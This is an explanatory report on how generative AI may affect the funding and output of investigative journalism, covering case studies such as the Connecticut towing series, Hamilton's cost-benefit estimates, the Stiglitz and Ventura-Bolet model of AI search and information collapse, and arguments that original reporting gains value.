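# Generative AI and Investigative Journalism: Is Scrutiny of Governments, Companies and AI Developers Weakening?

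## What investigative reporting does, what it costs and who pays for it

Investigative reporting is original reporting that takes weeks or months and reveals matters of public importance that someone wants to hide. Its usual subjects are governments, companies and criminal networks. Newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and a growing number of nonprofit websites do this work, and they often lose money on individual stories. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in the news business have argued over how generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) will affect investigative reporting. It may reduce the income that supports investigations or make them cheaper, and it could well do both.

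A widely used definition comes from Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), a US association founded in 1975. As the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) quotes it, the story must come from the reporter's "own initiative and work product" and must matter to the audience, and in many cases its subjects would rather keep the facts quiet. The initiative requirement excludes daily stories about press conferences, which pass on what somebody chose to announce. It also excludes columns that argue from facts already public and summaries that restate what someone else found, whether a person or a program writes them. By GIJN's standard, leaked documents do not count as investigative reporting until reporters have checked them against other records and talked to people who know the subject.

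The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) makes a similar distinction in its 2026 review of 44 studies. Routine news often recycles available information, while an investigation starts from a hypothesis that the reporter has to confirm or abandon. GIJN counts some "quick hits" that take only a few days as investigations, but the expensive ones take longer. Entries to IRE's annual prize took six months on average to produce, the economist James T. Hamilton said in CJR's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017).

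### From a tip to a changed law

In the summer of 2022, a source at Connecticut's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Dave Altimari, a reporter at the nonprofit Connecticut Mirror, about a century-old state law that let a towing company sell a car 15 days after towing it if the DMV accepted that the car was worth $1,500 or less. Altimari's colleague Ginny Monk, who covered housing, had been hearing from renters whose cars were towed from their own apartment complexes and lost, sometimes over an expired parking sticker. The two worked together on the story and brought in ProPublica, a national nonprofit newsroom that helps pay local reporters' salaries on such projects.

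They wanted to know how many cars the companies had sold, and that information was in the one-page forms a company files to get permission for a sale. According to Altimari's account for ProPublica, the DMV quoted $47,000 for the forms, a figure it now calls an error. The Mirror's lawyer appealed to the state's Freedom of Information Commission and in April 2023 settled on $1,900. The forms arrived in batches, and many were handwritten and heavily blacked out. By early 2025 the reporters had about 4,200, and the agency's lawyer said thousands more were still to come.

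So the reporters looked for other evidence. They asked police departments for their call logs, because towing companies must notify the police within two hours of taking a car. They also requested the DMV's own investigations of towing companies, which took four months to arrive. On weekends they distributed flyers in English and Spanish at apartment complexes and got more than a hundred responses. To trace the owner of one car from its identification number, Monk read registers sorted by surname at a city hall. She told ProPublica's podcast that she had reached the letter D on the fourth day when an employee quietly looked up the name for her. ProPublica's data reporters compared the companies' valuations with book values, and ProPublica reported that the companies were drastically undervaluing cars, which let them sell sooner.

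A story like this must still pass several checks before publication. GIJN's list includes verifying the story line by line, repeating any data analysis and having a lawyer review it. For the line-by-line check, every statement must rest on a source, and preferably on several independent ones. Reporters also put their findings to the people and institutions concerned, partly out of fairness and partly as a further test, since the subject of a story often knows things that the reporter does not. ProPublica's standards for its staff call for "a real effort to obtain a response" from anyone a story shows in a bad light, and for a reasonable time to answer.

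The first towing story appeared on 5 January 2025, more than two years after the reporters began work. The DMV announced a review within a day. In May the legislature rewrote the law, and towing companies must now wait at least 30 days before selling a towed car. The series won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for local reporting. When it reported the award, CT Mirror (2026) credited 29 contributors besides the two reporters and ProPublica's two data specialists.

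### Where the money goes

Most of the money spent on investigative reporting pays for people's time. Vo (2022), in *Quantifying the I-Team opportunity gap*, itemised the cost of a year's work on a single story. A stipend of $20,000 covered half of each working week. Twenty-four public records requests cost $556.20, a reporting trip cost $1,104.20, and a few small items brought the total to $21,739.40. The stipend was 92 per cent of that total, which leaves out the two editors, researcher, fact-checker and publicist who also worked on the story, so the full cost must have been a good deal higher.

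Newsrooms that count staff time report higher costs. The Post and Courier in Charleston, South Carolina, prints a "What it cost" box with each story in its "Uncovered" series on local officials. The first story cost $38,000, according to GIJN's *How a US Newspaper Raised $1 Million to Fund Investigations*. The magazine Mother Jones (2016) estimated that one investigation cost roughly $350,000. Its reporter worked for four months as a guard in a private prison, and more than a dozen colleagues then helped with over a year of further reporting, checking, video production and legal review. At the top of the published range, LION Publishers' *Investigative reporting on a shoestring budget* cites a story that took a group of journalists two years and $750,000. These figures cover only published stories, and newsrooms also have to pay for pursuing tips that come to nothing.

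### Why the market supplies too little of it

When a story gets a law changed, everyone who lives under that law benefits, including people who never read or paid for the story. Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the producer cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. Investigative findings fit that description well. Readers can "free ride and let others pay", Hamilton told the American Press Institute.

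Hamilton, of Stanford University, tried to measure the gap in his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). His best-known case is a December 2008 series on North Carolina's probation system in Raleigh's News & Observer. In *Hamstrung in NC*, Ovaska, Neff and Raynor reported that 580 people had killed while on probation since the start of 2000, and that officers could not locate nearly 14,000 offenders. Theodis Beck, the state's correction secretary, conceded that many of the points were valid but complained of "serious omissions of fact" (*Response from Secretary Theodis Beck to the News & Observer Series*, 2008). The state then changed personnel, law, policies and spending.

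The series took six months and cost the paper $216,500. Hamilton estimated that each dollar spent produced $287 in net benefits to the public in the first full year of the reforms, or about $62 million in total, mostly from prevented murders. Only 6 per cent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. He told CJR that a tenth of the benefit would have nearly doubled the size of the newsroom, but the paper had no way of collecting it.

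How does one get to a figure like $287? Hamilton sets out the working for another of his cases, the Washington Post's series on shootings by police in the US capital, in an article for Nieman Reports. The series cost about $487,000. Police killed 12 people in 1998 and four in 1999, after the series had led the police chief to tighten the rules on firing and add training. Hamilton counts eight deaths averted and values each at $9.2 million, the figure that US regulators use for a "statistical life". He then takes off the $4.2 million that the police spent on extra training:

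(8 × $9.2 million − $4.2 million) ÷ $0.487 million ≈ $142 per dollar of reporting

The estimate of eight deaths averted is the weakest part of the calculation. Counts this small fluctuate from year to year, and the series was about an unusual surge in shootings. Surges tend to subside, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. But even if the series averted only one death, and the whole cost of the training is counted against it, it still returned about $10 for each dollar spent.

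A more serious problem is that Hamilton chose successful investigations. He also examined 12,000 entries to IRE's prize from 1979 to 2010. Nearly 15 per cent led to investigations by others, 6 per cent to resignations and slightly more than 1 per cent to new laws, even though these were stories that someone thought worth entering for a prize. The typical investigation therefore returns far less than $287 per dollar spent. But investigative reporting can be worth its cost even if most investigations achieve nothing. If one in a hundred returned $287 per dollar and 99 others of the same cost returned nothing, the average return would still be nearly $3 per dollar.

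Competitors make it harder still to earn the cost back. "It is always cheaper to repeat a story than to find one," Hamilton told CJR. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, so a rival can rewrite the main finding within minutes and sell advertising next to it. When the Washington Post, CNN and NPR picked up the Mother Jones prison story, their coverage must have brought the magazine some readers and perhaps some donors, but they ran the story without paying the $350,000 it cost to produce.

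Investigative reporting also has a watchdog effect, which is the change in how officials or firms behave because reporters may expose them. Much of this effect consists of wrongdoing that never happens. The Post and Courier found that South Carolina gas authorities had spent $160,000 on one conference trip to Portland, Oregon, with spouses and winery tours. The officials replied that such meetings were purely educational. Some agencies later cancelled their own conferences, and Tony Bartelme, one of the reporters, explained in WFAE's *$160K Bill That Includes Winery Tours?* (2021) that "they know they're being watched". Bartelme is not a neutral source, but research on places that have lost their newspapers also suggests that scrutiny changes behaviour. Preventing such trips doesn't help sell newspapers, because people don't buy them to read about trips that officials decided not to take.

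### Who pays

Four kinds of money have kept the work going: advertising, subscriptions, profits from popular content, and donations and grants.

Advertising funded most American newspapers in the last decades of the twentieth century. In Reason's *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*, the media critic Jack Shafer describes publishers earning profit margins of 30 per cent and hiring freely. Those margins depended on an advertising monopoly, which Shafer says cable television and the web had begun to break by about 2000.

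Subscriptions now matter more to many newspapers, and they suit large ones best, because a paper with many subscribers can spread the fixed cost of an investigation over all of them. A regional paper has fewer subscribers to share that cost. In *How the Post and Courier raised more than $1 million*, the paper's executive editor, Phillips, reports that in its experience digital subscriptions can pay for daily journalism, but deep investigations need another source of funds.

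A general newspaper or commercial broadcaster earns advertising and subscription money from sport, weather, recipes and celebrity news, and spends part of it on investigative reporters who may publish three times a year. This works only as long as the owner is willing to fund them. Hamilton found that papers associated with family ownership, such as The New York Times and The Seattle Times, had strong records in investigative awards.

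Nonprofit outlets rely on donations and grants. In 2016 readers supplied 70 per cent of Mother Jones's budget and foundations about 15 per cent. The Connecticut Mirror employs six people in development and business to support a news staff of 20. Some commercial papers also raise donations. The Post and Courier raised more than $500,000 from 1,600 donors for "Uncovered", enough to run its investigative team for a year. For *Fundraising in support of investigative journalism*, Swicegood and Verrette (2026) worked with 13 local newsrooms, which consistently said that their audiences do not understand what deep reporting costs. The researchers gave the newsrooms material for explaining the cost. Three newsrooms later reported more donations and none reported a decline, but only seven completed the final survey, so the evidence that such explanations increase donations is weak.

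### What a search visit is worth, and what AI does to it

Readers have to find an outlet before they can subscribe or donate, and many find it through a search engine. When someone clicks on an unpaid Google result (an organic click), the visit adds to the site's referral traffic, meaning visits that arrive through a link elsewhere. The publisher earns a little from each advertisement on the page, which also carries an invitation to sign up for a newsletter, subscribe or donate.

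A visit earns a publisher very little from advertising. More than a million people read the Mother Jones prison story, and its banner advertisements brought in about $5,000, or half a cent per reader, against a cost of up to 35 cents per reader. Asking readers for donations is worth more. That summer the magazine set out to find 2,000 readers who would each give $15 a month, which was 0.02 per cent of the nine to ten million people who visited its site every month. That would bring in $360,000 a year, or nearly four cents per visitor. In about six weeks 2,129 people signed up, though their gifts were smaller than the magazine had hoped, and Poynter (2017) later reported that its monthly income from regular donors tripled over six months. Four cents is probably too high a value for a visit from a search engine, since some of those donors will have come through the magazine's newsletter or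 print edition and a person looking up one fact is unlikely to donate, but a publisher that loses such a visit still loses more than the half-cent of advertising.

Generative AI can answer readers' questions without sending them to a publisher's website. Google shows AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, on many search results pages, usually above the links. Google's AI Mode answers in a chat instead of listing links. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Perplexity can also search the web. All of these tools find relevant pages and pass their text to a language model, which writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages. If the answer is good enough, the reader doesn't click on any of them. This is called a zero-click search, and it leaves the publisher unable to show the reader an advertisement or invite them to subscribe. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) quotes a pitch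 in which Perplexity advertised this as a convenience: "There is no need to click on different links".

These products depend on crawlers, programs that copy web pages for a search index, for training a model or for answering a user's question. Search engines have always copied news sites, and publishers put up with it because it brought them visitors. Copying for training or AI answers is much less certain to do so. News is a noticeable part of what crawlers collect. The New York Times found that its articles made up 1.2 per cent of a reconstruction of the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some AI companies pay to license articles, but according to the Tow Center, most news organisations had no such deal in May 2025.

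The fear, therefore, is that generative AI will lead fewer people to visit news sites, so that the sites earn less and carry out fewer investigations, and officials and companies face weaker scrutiny. Each of these steps may or may not follow from the one before. A nonprofit funded by grants may lose little income when visits fall, and a newspaper that is short of money could cut either its sports desk or its investigative team first.

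There are three views on how generative AI affects investigative reporting. Some think it is taking away the field's readers and income while using its articles. Others think the field's problems began long before ChatGPT and that AI is not their main cause. They also think original reporting gains value once machines can summarise everything else. A third group expects AI to make investigations cheaper by doing much of the sifting through documents and data that now takes reporters months.

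## The view that generative AI is starving investigative reporting

Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others, says AI is "basically stealing information from legacy media", which then lacks "the resources or incentives to produce information" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*).

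Stiglitz developed the argument with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia University, in *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge* (2026). They start from the observation that people used to get questions answered only by asking other people, including those who write newspapers. Now they can also ask a machine, which is quicker and cheaper, but its answers rest on what journalists, scientists and other people have found out. A reader who takes the answer from the machine never visits the newspaper, and the newspaper loses the income that paid for the finding. AI also cuts the cost of making things up far more than the cost of finding things out, because a false story needs no records requests, interviews or legal review. Reporters therefore earn less from each new fact while competing with more falsehood. They produce less, which eventually leaves the machine with less to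 draw on, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet see a danger that the two systems "fall together".

On this view, AI can starve investigative reporting by drawing readers away, even if it can't do the reporting itself, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligent AI. Proponents think this is already happening. They think people are still better at investigative research, though the advantage may narrow. A chatbot can summarise the Connecticut towing series in a paragraph, but reporters spent more than two years gathering the evidence.

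Some publishers share the alarm. In an opinion on the website of a South African publishers' association, the High-Level Panel on Public Interest Media, which includes two Nobel laureates, describes an "existential financial and political crisis". The panel also warns that generative AI could speed up state-backed manipulation of information, which it says targeted as many as 90 countries in 2024.

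### Attention, authority and courage

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, reach a similar conclusion for reasons that have little to do with money. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI systems damage the rule of law, universities and the free press even when people use them as their makers intended. They define the press as a shared enterprise that informs public debate and, "on its better days", holds the powerful to account. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) summarises their position as a claim that the design of these systems is incompatible with such institutions.

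Hartzog and Silbey's argument about journalism begins with readers' limited attention. AI makes text nearly free to produce, and the more text there is, the less attention readers can give to any one piece. Corrections suffer most, because refuting a falsehood takes far more effort than inventing it. A newsroom that has spent six months on a story has to compete with material that took a few seconds to produce. Hartzog and Silbey concede that the internet had already created a similar glut, but they think AI makes it much worse.

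They also worry that software that writes plausible, good-enough text tempts reporters to take shortcuts. The best journalism, they argue, depends on knowing what to ask and daring to ask it, and "AI systems cannot be brave." They add that these systems belong to some of the richest people and most powerful companies in the world, which a watchdog press ought to investigate. Readers who get used to agreeable chatbot answers may also lose patience with reporters, whose job includes telling people things they don't want to hear.

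Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, calls the paper one of the most lucid he has read in years, but he thinks its criticisms apply to current generative AI, not to every possible kind. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that public trust in institutions has fallen year after year, which makes it hard to say how much of the damage AI caused. Hartzog and Silbey do not try to measure AI's share. They also repeat a warning that models decay when developers train them on too much of their own output. However, developers choose their training data, and new models have so far kept getting more capable.

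The point about courage is sound, but it implies a threat to investigative reporting only if newsrooms let software decide what to ask. A reporter who uses a program to search 4,000 forms still has to choose the question, telephone the towing company and face its lawyers. The loss of attention is a more serious threat to such a reporter, and economists can model it mathematically.

### A model of the news business

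*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, September 2025) describes newspapers' old reliance on advertising as "a peculiar, but workable, solution" to the public-good problem. Search engines and social networks weakened that arrangement before AI did, in two ways that the paper distinguishes.

The competitive effect is the loss of readers' time to something else. A social network that publishes no news still reduces what a newspaper can earn if people scroll through it when they would otherwise read the paper. The "theft effect" is the use of the newspaper's own findings to attract those readers, as when an AI Overview answers a question with facts from an article. "Theft" is the economists' label, not a legal finding. They expect AI to take more from newspapers than search engines did, because an answer that blends several sources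 gives readers less reason to look at any one of them. The economists separate the two effects because each calls for different policies, but in their equations both work through the same quantity, λ.

The model has many news producers, all alike at the start, and readers who divide their time among them. Only some readers, whom the paper calls informed, can tell truth from lies at no cost. Readers pay nothing, and advertisers pay producers for the time readers spend on their pages.

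| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T, L | New truthful information and new lies from all producers together |
| T_n, L_n | The same for a single producer |
| λ (lambda) | Share of readers' search time that does not go to producers' own pages |
| ω (omega) | Share of readers who can tell truth from lies |
| v_I, v_U | Value of new information to informed and uninformed readers |
| σ (sigma) | How strongly reading time responds to the amount of news (between 0 and 1) |
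| c | General level of reporting costs |
| ε (epsilon) | How steeply costs rise with output (above 1) |
| θ (theta) | Cost of a lie relative to the cost of a truth (between 0 and 1) |

An informed reader spends v_I × T^σ minutes on new information and ignores the lies. An uninformed reader spends v_U × (T + L)^σ minutes, because to that reader a lie looks like any other news. With σ at 0.5, four times as much news doubles the reading time. Readers divide their minutes according to how much each producer publishes, so a newspaper with 2 per cent of the truthful news gets 2 per cent of informed readers' time. One producer's revenue is therefore

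(1−λ) × [ω v_I T^(σ−1) T_n + (1−ω) v_U (T + L)^(σ−1) (T_n + L_n)]

The part before the plus sign in the square brackets is income from informed readers, and the rest is income from everyone else. Since σ is below 1, each item earns less when other producers publish more. The producer's cost is

(c/ε) × (T_n + θL_n)^ε

With ε at 2, doubling the output quadruples the cost, on the idea that producers take the easy stories first.

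Whether it pays to lie depends on a simple comparison. A true item earns money from both kinds of reader. A lie earns money only from the uninformed, but it costs only θ times as much to make. As long as nobody else is lying, producers stick to the truth if a lie would bring in less than θ times what a true item brings in:

(1−ω) v_U < θ × [ω v_I + (1−ω) v_U]

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet write the same condition as [ωv_I / ((1−ω)v_U)] × [θ / (1−θ)] > 1. If both groups value news equally, this simplifies to ω + θ > 1. For instance, if 60 per cent of readers can spot a lie, lying is unprofitable as long as a lie costs more than 40 per cent as much as the truth.

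When the condition holds, producers add true items until the next one would cost as much as it earns. Because they are all alike, this happens where c × T^(ε−1) equals (1−λ)(ωv_I + (1−ω)v_U) × T^(σ−1). Solving for T gives the paper's Proposition 1:

T = [(1−λ)(ωv_I + (1−ω)v_U) / c]^(1/(ε−σ))

### How much reporting a lost visit costs

This example sets ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, which makes the exponent 2/3, and holds v_I, v_U and c fixed. If AI answers take a tenth of the time that readers used to spend on producers' own pages, 1−λ falls by 10 per cent, and new truthful information falls to 0.9^(2/3), or about 93 per cent, of its former level. If AI answers take 40 per cent of that time, new truthful information falls to 0.6^(2/3), or about 71 per cent, of its former level. Output falls by less than visits because producers drop their most expensive items first, and the remaining items face less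 competition.

These percentages depend heavily on ε and σ, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet do not estimate. In their charts, they set ε at 1.5 and σ at 0.5. This makes the exponent 1, so a 40 per cent loss of visits reduces new information by 40 per cent.

Lower costs can make up for lost visits, because the formula divides (1−λ) by c. To cancel the loss completely, costs must fall by the same proportion as visits, which is 10 per cent in the milder case and 40 per cent in the harsher one. People who expect AI to make investigations cheaper are predicting a fall in c, but c is the cost of the whole investigation. If sifting documents took up a quarter of the budget and AI cut that expense by four-fifths, c would fall by 20 per cent, half the fall needed to offset a 40 per cent loss of visits.

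### Why better answers could make things worse

In 1980 Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman published a paradox about financial markets. If share prices reflected everything anyone could know about a company, nobody would pay to research it, because the price would already reveal what they could learn. But if nobody did the research, prices could not reflect that information. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must reflect information only partly, or there would be no reward for gathering it.

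Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet apply the same logic to AI answers. Chatbots still make mistakes, so careful readers check the original article, and reporting still earns some reward. As the answers become more reliable, fewer readers check. If AI became reliable enough that everyone got all their information from it, no reporter would earn anything from a finding, and there would soon be nothing new for the AI to pass on. On this argument, an AI company that fixed every error in its summaries would leave the newspaper worse off.

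To study how far the decline would go, the paper adds a stock of knowledge that grows with new reporting and loses value as the world changes. The stock affects both the value and the cost of further reporting. When people know very little, each discovery makes the next one cheaper and more useful. When they know a lot, the easy findings have gone. This produces a tipping point. The stock settles at a healthy level if it is above that point, but if it is below, reporting shrinks until none is left, which the paper calls "information collapse".

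Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose the values behind the paper's charts for illustration. With those values, when λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, producers lose a quarter of their direct visits, and solving the equation shows that the long-run stock of information falls by about 19 per cent. The stock falls less than the visits because scarcity makes new findings worth more relative to their cost. But once λ passes roughly 0.5, no level of reporting can sustain itself and the stock falls to zero. A modest decline in information after the first losses of visits would therefore be poor evidence that later losses will be harmless. The model cannot show whether real news markets have such a threshold, or where it lies.

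AI also helps readers find and understand what reporters have already published, and the model includes this effect. The paper compares society's stock of information to a pie, of which each person can reach only a slice. Better technology immediately enlarges everyone's slice, and people praise it. But the pie then begins to shrink, so readers may end up with more or less than they started with. The paper draws a firm conclusion only about λ. When AI takes visits and nothing else changes, both the stock of information and the public's knowledge fall.

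### What cheaper lies do

If lies are cheap enough, or enough readers cannot recognise them, the truth-only condition fails and producers publish both. Proposition 2 in the paper gives the share of lies in new information:

P = 1 − [(ωv_I / ((1−ω)v_U)) × (θ / (1−θ))]^(1/(1−σ))

The share settles at this level because each kind of content becomes less profitable as it becomes more common. When most stories are false, a true one earns a lot from informed readers, who have little else to read. False stories become more profitable than true ones once nearly everything published is true.

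This example keeps ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, and assumes that 60 per cent of readers can spot a lie and that they value news as much as the readers who cannot. If a lie costs 40 per cent as much to produce as the truth, there are no lies. At 30 per cent, lies make up 59 per cent of new information, and the amount of truthful information falls by about 29 per cent, the same fall that a 40 per cent loss of visits causes. At 20 per cent, lies make up 86 per cent, and the amount of truthful information falls by more than half. Honest reporting shrinks because lies take up the time of readers who cannot tell the difference, so true stories earn less from those readers. The same totals can come from some producers publishing only the truth and others publishing only lies, so the result does not depend on honest newspapers starting to lie.

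λ does not appear in the formula for P. Lost visits therefore cut truth and lies in the same proportion, and AI search by itself would leave the mixture unchanged. Changes in θ and ω alter the mixture, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are more confident about one than about the other. They regard it as nearly certain that AI lowers θ, the relative cost of lying. Its effect on ω could go either way, since AI helps people to disguise lies and also to detect them. They call this the "drone war effect" and presume that the disguisers are ahead, partly because readers don't stop to check everything they read. Experiments and counts of AI-written sites can test that presumption, but the paper contains none.

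### What the model leaves out

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out subscriptions. This matters a good deal for investigative reporting, much of which depends on subscribers, donors and grants. Suppose only half of what an outlet earns from a new story depends on visits, and the other half comes from people whom AI answers do not divert. With ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, a 40 per cent loss of visits then cuts new information by 14 per cent instead of 29. The lower figure may understate the damage, because an outlet that loses casual visitors could keep its present supporters for years but fail to replace them as they gradually leave.

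The model also leaves out reputation, so producers face no later penalty for lying and get no credit for a record of accuracy. Real newspapers can lose readers and lawsuits over a false story, so lying costs them more than θ implies. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that adding reputation "might turn out to be an important extension", and they cite a field experiment in which worry about AI-made falsehoods increased demand for the most trusted sources.

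In the model, revenue is proportional to the time readers spend on a site, but a real publisher gains much more from a visitor who may subscribe or donate than from one who looks up a single fact. If AI answers mostly replace quick look-ups, a count of lost clicks will overstate the lost income. How many clicks publishers have lost is an empirical question.

The model's most damaging simplification for investigative reporting is that all true information is alike. A football score and the News & Observer's findings on probation both add to T, at the same c and with the same value to readers. A 29 per cent fall in T could therefore mean either that newspapers stopped rewriting each other's stories and kept every investigation, or that they closed their investigative teams and kept reporting football. The model also assumes that no two producers publish the same information, which rules out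 rivals who copy an investigation.

Some of the omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, costs rise smoothly from zero, so a producer who loses income publishes a little less. But an outlet that can pay for only three months of a six-month investigation may have nothing to print. The paper also measures welfare by how much readers know, which leaves out changed laws and the watchdog effect.

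### A published discussion and a second paper

Wei Li, an economist at the University of British Columbia, discussed the model at length when Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presented it. Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information*, calls it "clean" and accepts its main mechanism. Services that summarise or collect news take some readers from publishers (business stealing) but also lead people to read more news overall (readership expansion), and she mainly asks for the threshold at which one effect outweighs the other. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet mention in a footnote that studies of earlier news aggregators found such an expansion.

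In the truth-only case, their formula gives a rough threshold because it multiplies the value that readers place on new information by 1−λ. If AI takes 10 per cent of direct visits, that value has to rise by 11 per cent to keep reporting at its previous level. If AI takes 40 per cent, it has to rise by 67 per cent. An 11 per cent rise is easy to imagine. A 67 per cent rise would require people to become far keener on news than they are now, and to read much of the additional news on publishers' own pages.

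Li also objects to the sharp division between truth and lies. She would prefer a scale of quality, with the chance of detection varying along it, which would suit a web full of text that is merely thin or slightly wrong. She would also let readers decide how much effort to spend on checking, whereas the model fixes ω in advance. She points out that AI lets liars target the people most likely to believe them, including some who would normally count as informed. Above all, she asks for numbers, even rough ones, because without them the reader is "left unsure how large the effects might be".

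In the version of 24 September 2025, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet thank Li and refer to her work on targeting in a footnote. They name measuring λ, ω and θ as a task for future research. They also leave open how AI companies would choose λ. They suggest that a single dominant company would have a reason to hold back, because taking too many readers would destroy its future supply of news. Competing companies might not hold back, since each could hope that the others would.

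Their second paper, *Information in the Age of AI: Challenges and Solutions*, appeared in December 2025 in the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, according to Columbia Business School's *Joseph E. Stiglitz* page. In an interview about it, Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, the two men discuss three possible states: one with only truth, a mixed one, and one in which the information system has collapsed. Stiglitz places society in the mixed state, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet fears that the forces in the model push towards the state with only lies, because falsehood has never been so cheap relative to truth. The main remedies they propose are payment for publishers and public funding. Neither gives a figure for ω or θ, so their view of where society stands is a judgement rather than an estimate, and they have not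 provided the numbers Li asked for.

The model's equations prove only what follows from their assumptions, and they contain no data from any newsroom. Some commentators have nonetheless overstated what the model shows. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* (2026) presents it as "economic proof" of what Australians already suspected about their information environment. Stiglitz is more careful. In talk slides hosted by Columbia Business School, he describes the answers as "ambiguous", with both technical and economic uncertainties.

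## The view that AI is not the main cause and that original reporting gains value

American newspapers lost most of their advertising before ChatGPT existed. According to the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, they took in about $49 billion from advertisers in 2005 and less than $10 billion in 2022, a fall of 80 per cent before adjusting for inflation. Their newsrooms employed about 71,000 people in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. People who doubt that AI is the main threat to investigative reporting base their case on these figures. Many of them are also hopeful, though the figures do not establish this, that facts only a reporter could have found will be worth more once machines can summarise everything already published.

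### Where the money went before 2022

US newspapers' revenue from small ads for jobs, cars and flats fell from $19.6 billion in 2000 to $4.6 billion in 2012, according to the Newspaper Association of America. Craigslist and similar sites let people place most such ads for free, and economists have used Craigslist's arrival in different cities at different times to measure the harm to local papers. Google and Facebook then let businesses target ads by what people searched for or liked, which was impossible in print. Publishers also came to rely on social networks for visitors, and the networks could stop sending them.

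Some owners made matters worse. The property investor Sam Zell took over the Tribune Company in 2007, mostly with borrowed money, and it filed for bankruptcy a year later with about $13 billion in debt. In 2021 the hedge fund Alden Global Capital bought Tribune Publishing, which by then owned the newspapers, and within days offered staff money to leave. McKay Coppins reported in The Atlantic that the Chicago Tribune lost a quarter of its newsroom, including a reporter who had helped expose the Illinois governor's offshore companies.

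The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news also rose, from 29 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2022, according to the Reuters Institute's international surveys. Many younger people now get news from individuals who explain events in short videos. *Journalism is at a crossroads*, an essay published by the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, names Hugo Travers in France and Emilio Doménech in Spain among those who reach millions.

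### What the earlier decline leaves open

This history shows that AI did not start the decline, but not how much AI adds to it. A newspaper with a 30 per cent profit margin can lose a tenth of its revenue and keep every reporter, but one that only breaks even has to cut costs. AI search could therefore do more harm to newsrooms now than a larger loss of revenue did in the 1990s.

The figures also give some support to the view that AI is depriving investigative reporting of money, because they suggest that newsrooms shrink when revenue falls. But newsroom jobs fell by 57 per cent while advertising revenue fell by 80 per cent, over slightly different years, so a forecast that assumes jobs fall in proportion to revenue is probably too pessimistic.

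The history is mainly a reason not to blame AI for every visit lost since 2022. According to the analytics company Chartbeat, Google search sent a third fewer visits to news sites in the year to November 2025. Some of that fall might have happened without AI. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, similarly argues in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that reports of dramatic losses often rely on "traffic changes that occurred prior to the roll out of AI features". The best way to settle this is an experiment in which some people see search results with AI summaries and others see the same results without them.

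### Why facts that nobody else has could gain value

Dozens of sites can tell a reader tomorrow's weather or the date of a rail strike, so an AI answer can replace a visit to any of them. The same goes for listings and for news that one outlet has rewritten from another. An investigation is different because its findings are not on any other site, and a chatbot cannot pass them on until a reporter publishes them.

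*Journalism is at a crossroads* calls new facts "the one thing no machine can produce". That is too strong, since software that compares thousands of car valuations can find a pattern nobody had noticed. The essay's examples are more convincing: obtaining a confidential document, winning a whistleblower's trust and confronting a minister.

In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, thinks that articles will lose value while the work behind them (detecting, verifying and making sense of things) will gain it, and that newsrooms could sell this work separately. She describes iTromsø, a newspaper in Arctic Norway with an editorial staff of 25, which used econometrics to study whether short-term rentals push up housing prices and published the uncertainty along with the result. Fang imagines the same analysis running continuously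 for every city, with policymakers, renters and AI assistants drawing on it, but concedes that such a product may never exist.

Fang expects money to concentrate among premium brands with loyal readers and suppliers of basic information that operate at enormous scale on tiny margins. The middle, where she places most publishers, "hollows out". The News & Observer, which exposed the failures of North Carolina's probation system, and Charleston's Post and Courier are regional papers with a general readership, which could put them in that middle group. A national brand is unlikely to spend six months on one state's probation officers. Even if Fang is right about journalism as a whole, officials in Raleigh and Charleston could face fewer reporters and less scrutiny.

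### What news executives plan to do

Nic Newman surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, published in January. They expect visits from search engines to fall by 43 per cent over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, and they plan to respond with original reporting and video. Newman asked whether they should do more or less of various kinds of journalism. The share answering "more" exceeded the share answering "less" by 91 percentage points for original investigations and reporting from the scene. "Less" led by 38 points for general news and by 42 for service journalism, such as practical advice.

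The executives largely agree with the scarcity argument, but that is weak evidence that investigations will increase. Newman invited senior people rather than drawing a random sample, and few editors would tell a researcher that they want less original reporting. The plans also need money, and two-thirds of the executives said that AI had saved no jobs so far, so most have no savings on salaries to spend on investigators. Meanwhile, 76 per cent want their staff to behave more like online creators, and most plan to put more resources into YouTube. Reporters who spend time filming short videos have less time to investigate.

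### Google's account of clicks

Google's executives also say that people still want depth. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 interview in which Reid said that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". She described "less interest in sort of very shallow surface level reporting" and continuing demand for in-depth research. She gave no figures in the passage. Her main example was fashion blogs, whose readers enjoy the writer's company, but someone who has heard about a probation scandal may want only the main finding.

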